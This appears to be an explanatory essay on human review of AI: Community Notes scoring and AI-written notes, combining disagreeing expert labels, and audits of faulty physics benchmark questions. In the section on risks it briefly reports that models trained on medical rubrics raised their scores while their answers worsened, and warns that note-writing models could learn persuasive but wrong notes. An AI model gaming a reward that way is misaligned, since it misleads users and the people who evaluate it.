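In July 2026 the site received 1,442 questions, compared with 207,204 in its busiest month, March 2014. Chatbots are only part of the cause, because the annual count had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. Newcomers had long complained of hostile treatment, and in one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% met obstacles such as closure, no reply or unexplained negative votes. But the count fell by another 92% in the three years after 2022, which is hard to explain without chatbots. The true fall is probably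 somewhat larger, because the database omits deleted questions and older questions have had more time to be deleted.

These figures count only questions, so they don't show how many people still read the site or correct its old answers. But a model that learns programming from the archive will increasingly learn about old tools, because hardly anyone is asking about new ones.

A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of a community site may still produce training data, since some AI developers train on conversations that users have allowed them to use. But no other programmer sees the chatbot's answer and points out that it leaves a security hole. Programming can probably cope with losing this review better than most subjects, because a computer can test much of the code, whereas advice about plumbing or tax can't be tested this way.

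Wikipedia's readership has fallen much less. Its co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that human traffic had fallen by 8%, which he called significant but not catastrophic, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Visits by AI companies' software, which doesn't fix mistakes, rose over the same period. Wales would not let AI edit articles directly, but thought it could alert editors to niche news they might otherwise miss.

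### How Community Notes scores a note

Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by argument, while Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a formula. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with sources, and other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The formula uses these ratings to score the note, and X shows it to everyone only if the score passes a threshold. X launched the system in 2021, and Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since introduced or tested similar ones.

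Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out the core of the formula. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating across the system, *i_u* is how readily the rater calls notes helpful, and *i_n* is the note's own helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f_u*, by the note's slant, *f_n*, so it raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The algorithm picks the values that best fit all the ratings. It infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, so nobody has to label which camp each rater belongs to. Viewpoint and slant account for as much of the ratings as they can, and only what remains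 counts towards *i_n*, which is the note's score.

Suppose that the raters form two opposed camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, that nobody is unusually lenient, and that the average rating is 0.5. Two notes each get 100 ratings, 90 from the first camp and 10 from the second:

| Note | Helpful, first camp | Helpful, second camp | Helpful, all ratings | Slant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised by one camp | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
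| Praised by both | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

For the first note, the formula gives 0.5 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 in the first camp and 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 in the second. Slant completely explains these ratings, so the note's helpfulness score is 0. Slant can't explain the second note's ratings, because both camps like it equally, so the extra 0.3 goes into its helpfulness score. A majority vote would have ranked the notes in the opposite order. Under this formula, a large camp can't get a note shown just by outnumbering the other.

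The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, and the pull weakens as a note gathers ratings. If the pull had the weight of five neutral ratings, a note that deserved a score of 0.5 would get 0.25 after five ratings and 0.45 after 50. This limits the influence of a few early enthusiasts, but it also penalises notes that few people have seen.

The score measures agreement between people who usually disagree. This agreement is some evidence of accuracy, because it filters out errors that appeal to only one side, but it isn't the same as truth. The viewpoints the algorithm finds mostly follow left-right politics, and the dose of an anti-sickness drug isn't a political matter. Raters from both camps could approve a note repeating Fujii's doses, since few would know better. An accurate note about an election could also score near zero if one camp refuses to accept it.

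### AI drafts that people revise

Since February 2026, X has also let people help revise notes that a model drafts. When a contributor with a good record flags a post, X's model Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate it and can suggest changes in their own words, and the system then decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses all of these notes up to 5 May, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

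About 40% of the written suggestions challenged a claim. Another 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Nearly half contained nothing verifiable. The system used 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31% of those about wording or format, but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement.

The last version of a note scored higher on average than the first, and notes with more versions improved more, though scores often fell from one version to the next. De and colleagues report the largest gains from suggestions that challenge the draft's main claim, but their estimates don't clearly support this. Such suggestions were associated with an extra rise of 0.085 in a note's score, compared with 0.086 for comments about the system's policies and 0.081 for formatting edits. The analysis covers only 285 revisions, too few to distinguish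 between estimates this close.

Some of the improvement may also be due to chance. The system is more likely to replace low-scoring drafts, and a draft that scored low partly by bad luck would tend to be followed by a higher-scoring one whatever people suggested. De and colleagues adjusted for the earlier score when they compared types of suggestion, but they had no comparison group of drafts that the model revised without human help.

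Only 1.8% of the revised notes achieved helpful status and so reached the public, compared with 9.0% of notes by people and 14.1% of notes by AI systems working alone. A shortage of raters seems to be a large part of the reason. A note needs at least five ratings to get a score, and the median revised note had only five raters across all its versions, compared with 23 for notes by people. X treats every version as a new note, so its ratings start from zero, and only 41% of those who rated the first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward, using the people who rated both versions to estimate how the others would have changed their ratings.

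The system has some use despite its low success rate, because a revised AI draft was the only note proposed on 76.5% of the posts in question.

### AI writers against human writers

X also lets outsiders run AI systems that write notes automatically. Li and Bakker built one and ran it for three months from November 2025 (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). For each post that users had flagged, one model searched the web and X for evidence. A second model decided whether a note was justified and, if so, wrote it. It rejected 29% of the posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and another 7% for lack of evidence. The system published 1,614 notes, labelled as AI-written, and Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes by people on the same set of posts.

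X showed the public 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, but 1.12% of the AI notes were finally judged "not helpful", compared with 4.13% of the human notes.

The comparison isn't fair to the AI system, because it could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at once. Where a post had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes ended up with a median of 22 ratings and the human notes with 51, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore compared the notes in several other ways:

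| Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| With at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |
| Written within 60 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Scored only by people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The figures in the last row are low because each note there has few ratings. None of the differences below the first row is statistically significant, so with equal exposure the two kinds of note had about the same chance of appearing. However, among raters who had seen everything on a post, the AI notes scored slightly but significantly higher on average, 0.21 against 0.18.

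Li and Bakker's main analysis covered 108,169 individual ratings. Raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In a version that sorts raters into three groups, the advantage was about as large on the left but only about 0.01 on the right. The simple averages support Li and Bakker's conclusion that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum, but this estimate shows almost no lead among right-leaning raters. Another reason for caution is that in a further check, which counted every post equally, the AI note scored higher in only 46.4% of pairs.

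Raters could also tick reasons for their verdicts. They more often credited the AI notes with good sources (58% against 51%) and less often called them argumentative or biased. But they also more often said that the AI note wasn't needed (37% of unfavourable or lukewarm ratings, against 26%), often because the system had corrected a joke. Raters chose "incorrect" about equally often for both kinds of note. This is the study's closest measure of accuracy, but it reflects only the raters' opinion.

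### Training on community ratings

Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose also using the ratings to train the models that write notes, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their reward model would predict how different types of rater would each judge a draft. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT, by contrast, was trained on the choices of a few dozen contractors and predicted a single preference. The Community Notes formula would turn the different raters' predicted ratings into a score, which would be the reward. In the example with two camps, a draft predicted to delight one camp and annoy the other would score 0, and one that 80% of each camp was predicted to like would score 0.3.

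The idea is attractive because this reward model would penalise disagreement, which an ordinary one hides in an average. It also uses judgements people already make for their own reasons. But repeated selection draws a model towards the beliefs of whoever does the selecting, so a model trained this way should end up with what both camps will accept, including anything both get wrong. Li and colleagues also expect it to settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest rewarding drafts that try something new.

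Community review produces far fewer verdicts than notes. In *Better with Experience*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 48,295 English notes on health posts from a period of about three and a half years and found that only 6,336 (13.12%) had enough agreement for a verdict either way. The individual ratings on the other notes contain some information, but not enough to determine whether those notes were good.

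Fu and colleagues built a system that learns from experience without this kind of training. After each note, an AI judge assesses how the system analysed the claim, searched for evidence and wrote the text. Another model turns the assessment into short advice, such as to check the original source and the denominator when a post quotes a statistic. The system looks up the relevant advice when a similar post appears. A second AI judge preferred the system's notes to the human ones in 89.6% of cases. AI notes had a far smaller lead with real raters on X, so the result may reflect the judge's preferences as much as the quality of the notes.

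### Which risks have appeared

Li and colleagues worry that a model trained for high ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. The worry is reasonable, because models trained on medical rubrics have learned to raise their scores while their answers got worse. Nobody has shown this happening with notes, but neither field study would have detected it, because both measured success by ratings.

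Bias among raters is easier to see. The people who rate X's revised AI drafts hold more polarised views than those who rate other notes. They are also more experienced, averaging 936 ratings each compared with 252, and 83% of them have earned the right to write notes. Suggestions from more active raters were associated with larger improvements, while suggestions from people at the political extremes were associated with smaller ones. A model trained on this feedback would learn mainly from a small and unusually committed group.

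Coordinated rating is a known weakness. De and colleagues cite earlier research showing that biased raters can manipulate the system. The formula makes this harder because it treats a group that always votes together as a single camp, and one camp can't raise a note's score alone. Members could get around this by voting like the other side for a while before they try to manipulate a score. Neither field study looked for such a campaign, so their results don't show whether one has taken place.

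Notes already cover topics unevenly. De and colleagues cite other research that found notes tend to appear on subjects that are easy to check. In Li and Bakker's test, the AI notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Training on the ratings could widen the gap, because the model would get the most practice on the easiest topics.

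There is also a shortage of raters, which seems to predate the surge in AI notes. X opened the system to AI writers only in June 2025, and Fu and colleagues' collection, in which seven in eight notes had no verdict, ends that October. A model can write as many notes as its owner will pay for, but each note needs ratings from volunteers on both sides.

The loss of human writers is the hardest of these risks to judge. Li and Bakker cite evidence that AI systems run by a small number of operators now write a substantial share of the notes on X. The total number of notes may have grown, so this doesn't show that people have stopped writing them. Stack Overflow is a discouraging precedent, but its users went there for answers, which a chatbot could give them. People who write notes want to correct something in public, and they may or may not still want to when a machine has usually corrected it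 already.

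## Combining reviewers who disagree

Community Notes can leave a note without a verdict when its raters disagree. But a developer who pays experts for training data usually wants one label for every item, and so has to combine their conflicting opinions. How well that works depends on how often the experts disagree and why.

### How often experts agree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed all 60,896 HealthBench verdicts in which physicians decided whether an answer met a particular criterion. The verdicts came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 criteria. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

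Raw agreement, the share of cases on which reviewers give the same verdict, was therefore about 78%. But the physicians passed 77% of answers, and two people who each pass 77% at random will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two physicians judge 100 answers, with roughly HealthBench's rates of passing and disagreement:

| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met | Total |
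|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 66 | 11 | 77 |
| First physician: not met | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

They agree on 66 + 12 = 78 answers. By chance alone, both would pass 0.77 × 0.77 = 59.3% and both would fail 0.23 × 0.23 = 5.3%, so chance agreement is 64.6%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.780 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.38$$

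Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It depends on the mix of cases as well as on the reviewers. If these physicians had passed only half of the answers, the same 78% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.56. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed less often, 72.6% of the time. But they had two answers to choose from, so chance agreement was only about 50% and their kappa was roughly 0.45, higher than the physicians'.

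GDPval, another OpenAI test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses samples of real professional work from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each grader gave a score of 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders, defined as 1 minus the difference between their scores, averaged 70.8%. An automated grader's agreement with the professionals was 65.7%.

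These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a tie against a win counts as half agreement. Graders who picked among the three verdicts at random would score about 56%. Patwardhan and colleagues said they didn't report kappa because the scores are ordered, but there is a weighted kappa for ordered scores. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's, so it may well fall as models improve.

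Lawyers have studied their own disagreements for decades. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on marking legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grade, meaning the share of the variation in grades that reflects the essays rather than the graders, was 0.58. The average of all 17 grades reached 0.96. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, predicts this improvement from the reliability ρ of one grader and the number of graders *k*:

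$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{17 \times 0.58}{1 + 16 \times 0.58} \approx 0.96$$

In a German study, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 mock exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

A reliability of 0.96 means that another 17 professors would probably give nearly the same average grades, but those grades could still be wrong. Nagl cites evidence that legal grades rise with an answer's length, its jargon and the legibility of the handwriting, and averaging can't remove a preference that all the graders share.

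### The arithmetic of voting

Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

Real reviewers have often read the same textbooks and follow the same instructions, so they can make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time, but all of them make the same mistake on 10% of questions. Each must then be right on 0.8/0.9 = 88.9% of the remaining questions. A majority of three gets 96.6% of those right, which is 0.9 × 0.966 = 86.9% of all questions.

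| Reviewers | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, shared mistake on one question in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 15 | 99.6% | Just under 90% |

With the shared mistake, adding reviewers cannot raise accuracy above 90%. Measuring agreement won't reveal the problem. On yes-or-no questions, two independent reviewers would agree 68% of the time, while two with the shared mistake would agree 82% of the time, because they always agree when they make it. A developer who chose a panel for its higher agreement would therefore get less accurate labels.

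### Weighting the votes

A majority vote also treats every reviewer as equally good. If one reviewer is right 95% of the time and two others only 60%, their majority is right 81.6% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the best reviewer alone.

A developer who knew these accuracies could use them to weight the votes. Suppose the best reviewer answers yes and the other two answer no. The chance of getting these votes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the true answer is yes, and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is no. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, yes is 89% likely given the votes, even though the majority answered no.

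Usually nobody knows the accuracies, because measuring them directly takes an answer key. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates the accuracies and the answers together. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to people's choices between AI answers. The steps are:

1. Start with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's.
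2. Treat these answers as true, and work out how often each reviewer gives each label for each true answer. The resulting table is the reviewer's confusion matrix. Also estimate how common each true answer is.
3. Use these figures to recalculate how likely each answer is for every question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability, until the numbers settle.

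Step 3 uses the same multiplication as the example above:

$$P(\text{answer to question } i \text{ is } t) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here π_t is how common answer *t* is, *y_ij* is the label that reviewer *j* gave to question *i*, and *C* is the chance, from that reviewer's confusion matrix, of giving this label when the truth is *t*. The matrix records more than overall accuracy. For example, if a physician passes nearly every answer, a fail from that physician is much stronger evidence than a pass.

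An alternative called GLAD gives each question a difficulty and each reviewer a single ability. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), GLAD suits data where some questions are much harder than others, but it can't represent a reviewer who errs mostly in one direction.

Dawid–Skene needs many labels from each reviewer. In one of the datasets Huang and colleagues used, most of the reviewers with extremely low scores had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A worse problem is that the method assumes reviewers make their mistakes independently. If three anaesthetists learned the dose from Fujii and a fourth has read Carlisle's analysis, the method will treat the fourth's correct answer as a likely mistake and give that doctor less weight on other questions too.

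A set of trusted answers can help prevent this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes using 400 human labels to set the starting estimates for two AI classifiers. Other methods, such as CARE, try to model the shared errors directly. According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), CARE estimates the biases of AI judges and the correlations between them without labels.

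### Discussion and measured outcomes

In adjudication, reviewers discuss a disagreement or another reviewer settles it. Unlike a vote, discussion can produce a rule that prevents similar disagreements later. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, used adjudication to label the opinions in 924 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Two annotators worked independently on batches of about 185 sentences, discussed their differences after each batch, and clarified the guidelines where the same dispute kept coming up. A later revision changed which words were marked in 48 sentences, but it didn't change any topic or sentiment labels.

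But a discussion can also end in agreement because one person is more senior or more confident. Nagl cites evidence that markers drift towards a grade they have already seen, which is a good reason to have reviewers record their verdicts before they see anyone else's. Discussion also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

A measured outcome, such as a biopsy for a scan, can provide a check on reviewers' judgments, but somebody still has to interpret it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% for atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer. In another study, pathologists who read the same atypia sample twice agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 53% of the time. Doctors mostly take biopsies when a scan looks suspicious, so most scans that a radiologist called clear lack this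 check.

Some work has no outcome that measures its quality. A strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench*. They instead had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and used that order as the standard. When practising lawyers chose between pairs of answers, their combined choices almost reproduced the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). The correlation for rubric scores from the same pool of lawyers was only 0.15. The gap was much smaller for individual judgements, 67% against 54%, so much of the advantage appears only after combining many comparisons. Because the intended order came from the instructions to the model, the result may not hold for the subtler differences between real pieces of legal work. It still suggests that some apparent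 disagreement between reviewers comes from how the developer asks for their verdicts.

### Why reviewers disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Donhauser and colleagues also had groups of three students label restaurant reviews and took the majority label. Two students misread the instructions and marked topics as "neutral" when a sentence didn't mention them. If both had been in the same group, they would have outvoted a student who had followed the instructions. Training, test questions with known answers and weighted votes all help against mistakes like this.

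Weighting might help much less with HealthBench. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. These figures mainly reflect whether some physicians are too strict or too lenient. A physician who makes random mistakes in both directions would be harder to spot. Repeat judgments of the same case could have revealed such inconsistency, but no physician judged a case twice.

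Other disagreements come from an unclear question. A separate group of physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Reviewers split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where only the medical knowledge was uncertain.

Surprisingly, doctors did not disagree most where medicine has no settled answer, perhaps because they can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Criteria about hedging did have the lowest disagreement of HealthBench's seven groups, at 19.2%. Rewriting unclear questions should reduce disagreement, but the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of the rest.

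Experts in the same profession also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They scored eight qualities from 1 to 5, after a 90-minute session to practise using the scales consistently. Even so, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality, far below the law professors' 0.58. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those on ADHD.

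Much of the disagreement was consistent. One of the eight qualities was whether a response made the limits of an AI clear. In 96% of the cases where one psychiatrist gave a response 4 on this quality, another gave it 2. The stricter psychiatrist explained in an interview that a response had to say explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional to get a high mark. The more generous one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging the two scores to 3 would represent neither psychiatrist's view.

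Jafari and colleagues see this disagreement as an irreducible conflict of values, but part of it seems to come from an unclear question. Both psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a response says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. If these were separate criteria, the remaining dispute would be about how much each should count, and a developer could settle that openly instead of averaging the ratings. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

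### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Storing only one label per answer hides how divided the reviewers were. If three out of five physicians pass an answer, training on all five labels pushes a model towards a 60% probability that the answer passes, whereas training on the majority label pushes it towards certainty. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that keeping all the labels also improves testing, because it shows whether a model was simply wrong or agreed with a minority of physicians.

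These arguments are convincing when reviewers really disagree, but they don't apply to careless mistakes. Keeping the students' misreadings would only teach a model to misread.

The spread of expert opinion can improve a decision even when a model must settle on one answer, such as when a safety filter has to pass or block a response. Suppose that passing a dangerous response is four times as bad as blocking a safe one. Take the share of experts who call a response dangerous as the probability *p* that it is. The expected harm is 4*p* from passing the response and 1 − *p* from blocking it, so the filter should block whenever *p* is above 20%. It should therefore block a response that a quarter of psychiatrists consider dangerous, even though a majority vote would pass it.

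German law bars examiners in law exams from marking a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, though they can give a weakly argued one fewer points. A dataset could likewise store several acceptable answers to a question. Nagl found no study that tested whether automatic graders treat such alternatives fairly.

On balance, it makes sense to store every reviewer's verdict and choose a single answer only when something requires one. A developer can calculate a majority from the individual votes but can't recover the votes from a majority label.

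### Learning whom to trust during training

Dawid–Skene does its work before training starts, and it needs several labels for at least some of the items. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead estimate each annotator's reliability during fine-tuning. They assume that an annotator's label is a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\text{annotator } i \text{ gives label } y) = \beta_i\,P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

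*K* is the number of possible labels, and β_i is the annotator's reliability, from 0 for pure guessing to 1. Training adjusts β_i together with the model. When a label doesn't match the model's prediction, training can change the prediction or lower β_i, and it moves towards whatever fits all the labels best. If an annotator's labels follow no pattern the model can learn, β_i falls towards zero and the annotator loses most of their influence.

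The researchers tested REALM on four sets of real human labels, each time combining the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels. The table gives the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model, in per cent:

| Task | All labels, unweighted | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
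| Film reviews | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

On toxic comments and film reviews, majority vote did worse than training on every label without combining them. The emotion labels came from trained raters of similar quality, so there was little to gain from distinguishing between the raters. When each item had only one label, which makes voting impossible, REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.8 to 7.7 points on the other three tasks.

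Choosing the best and worst annotators favours a method that tells them apart, so gains with a typical group would probably be smaller. REALM also cannot correct a mistake that most annotators make. The model learns to predict the mistake, and the annotators who got the answer right look unreliable.

Huang and colleagues used annotators' reliability to decide how much each comparison counts in training. They estimated reliability by running Dawid–Skene on 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, then gave more weight to comparisons where reliable annotators agreed. With equally reliable annotators and the scaling constant set to 1, a 3–2 vote counts 58% as much as a 5–0 vote. The weighting raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Of the six combinations of model and training method tried with these data, four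 improved on Arena-Hard and two got slightly worse.

The method also classified 29% of the comparisons as ties, up from 12% when every annotator counted equally, and left them out of training. Excluding ties removes noise, but it would also remove questions on which careful people disagree.

Rubric criteria can be unreliable too. In *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge marks 16 answers to the same question five times each on every criterion. If its verdict on a single answer keeps changing, an apparent difference between two answers may be due to chance. The method keeps a criterion if stable differences between the answers probably account for at least half the variation in their average marks. It generally drops the others from that question's reward, unless there is too little evidence to decide.

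More than 40% of the rubric signals on HealthBench were unstable. Dropping criteria raised the average score across five test sets in medicine, law, finance and other professional work from 30.6 to 33.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 43.9 to 47.5 for a 30-billion-parameter model. The comparison models also trained on the average of repeated verdicts, so asking the judge more often does not alone explain the gain. These are rubric scores, which can rise while answers get worse.

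Yin and colleagues also tried to make the judge more consistent by having it always pick its most likely next word. Its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with human experts was more than 15% lower than that of a judge that reasoned at length.

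## Errors in answers written by experts

A single expert often writes both a hard exam question and its reference answer, so there are no other experts' answers to combine with it. Other experts have to work through the questions again to find out how often such reference answers are wrong.

### An audit of physics questions

In September 2026 a team based mainly at Yale University did this for six physics tests in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues). The team wanted to explain why leading models scored below 50% on some well-known tests when physicists reported that the same models were very capable in practice.

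One of these was the physics part of a collection of very hard academic questions, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented in *Humanity's Last Exam*. It has 202 physics questions without images. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got up to five attempts at each and failed 98 of them every time. Physics PhD students then reviewed those 98. They saw the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and a preliminary review by an AI, and blamed each failure on one of three things:

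- **The question**, if its reference answer was wrong, its wording was ambiguous, or it lacked an assumption that a reader couldn't infer.
- **The grader**, if the question was sound and the model's answer was correct, but the grading software had rejected it.
- **The model**, if the question was sound and the model's answer was wrong.

Of the 98 questions, 86 were faulty, 4 had misgraded answers and 8 were real model errors. The faulty category took priority over the other two, whatever the model had answered. Two students reviewed 84 of the questions, and a third review settled the 24 cases in which they disagreed.

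For CMT-Benchmark, a test on the theory of condensed matter (solids and liquids), specialists reviewed all 50 questions, including those the model had answered correctly. Each question had one reviewer, who was supposed to outline a solution before reading the official one. Thirty questions were faulty. The reviewers repaired 29 and dropped the other.

The table gives the results for all six tests, with GPT-5.6-Sol's average score before and after the corrections:

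| Test | Questions reviewed | Faulty question | Misgraded | Model error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 98 failed, of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 56 failed, of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed, of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
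| UGPhysics | 22 failed, of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

Some of the faults were simple. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but its reference answer was −√2. The question's author had the right formula but made a mistake in the last step, which should have given 2 − √2. In PHYBench, the grading software gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

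The CritPt result is harder to interpret because the official answers are secret and the reviewers had to work out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against the reviewers' answers on the 56 questions before any repairs to the questions. Most of the rise therefore came from the new answers, the new grading or the choice of questions, but nobody without access to the official answers can tell which of these mattered most.

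### What the higher scores mean

The audit is good evidence that many of the questions were faulty. In 13 of the 24 disagreements on Humanity's Last Exam, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the model. Even if the model was at fault in all 13, at most 21 of its 98 failures were real errors. The students saw an AI's opinion before giving their own, which may have swayed them, but it would have had to sway them very often to overturn the result.

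The rise from 47.3% to 78.7% is weaker evidence, because the percentage rose only when the audit removed 86 questions. The model answered about 95.5 of the original 202 questions correctly, and about 91 of the 116 that remained.

The choice of those 86 questions also favoured the model. It had already answered 104 of the remaining 116 correctly during the audit, so a high score on them was almost guaranteed. Someone would have to repair the 86 questions instead of dropping them to find out how the model would do on a sound version of the whole test.

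Nobody reviewed the 104 questions that the model had passed. If an author and a model make the same mistake, the model gets credit for a wrong answer and the fault stays hidden. The condensed-matter test suggests that many faulty questions escape review this way. The model's original score of 61% on that test means about 30 correct answers, but only 20 of the 50 questions were sound, so it got credit for at least ten answers to faulty questions. The credit was fair where the model guessed the missing assumption that the author had in mind, which it may often have done, but a correct answer from a model is still not evidence that the question is sound.

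The rise on the condensed-matter test is more convincing, because the reviewers checked every question and kept 49 of them. The number of correct answers rose from about 30.5 to 42.7. This result is still somewhat uncertain, because each question had only one reviewer, the reviewers could use AI tools, and spelling out a missing assumption may make a question easier as well as clearer. But a separate audit supports it. Ansari and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, which describes expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions and a score of 88.4% on the corrected version. The original tests clearly understated what the models could do, although the exact corrected scores are less certain.

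### Earlier audits and the causes of errors

Researchers have known about faulty test questions for years. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study that found wrong labels throughout ten popular test sets. It also describes an earlier revision of GSM8K, a school mathematics test in which about 5% of the questions were invalid. After the revision, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place.

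In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam with one of its agents and outside experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The test's organisers then ran their own check and found an error rate of 18%. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since revised the test more systematically in *HLE-Verified*. Ansari and colleagues report that scores rose substantially as a result.

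Experts often leave out an assumption because it seems obvious to them. One CritPt question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, though their results differ by a factor of four. A physicist who has always used one of them could easily overlook the other.

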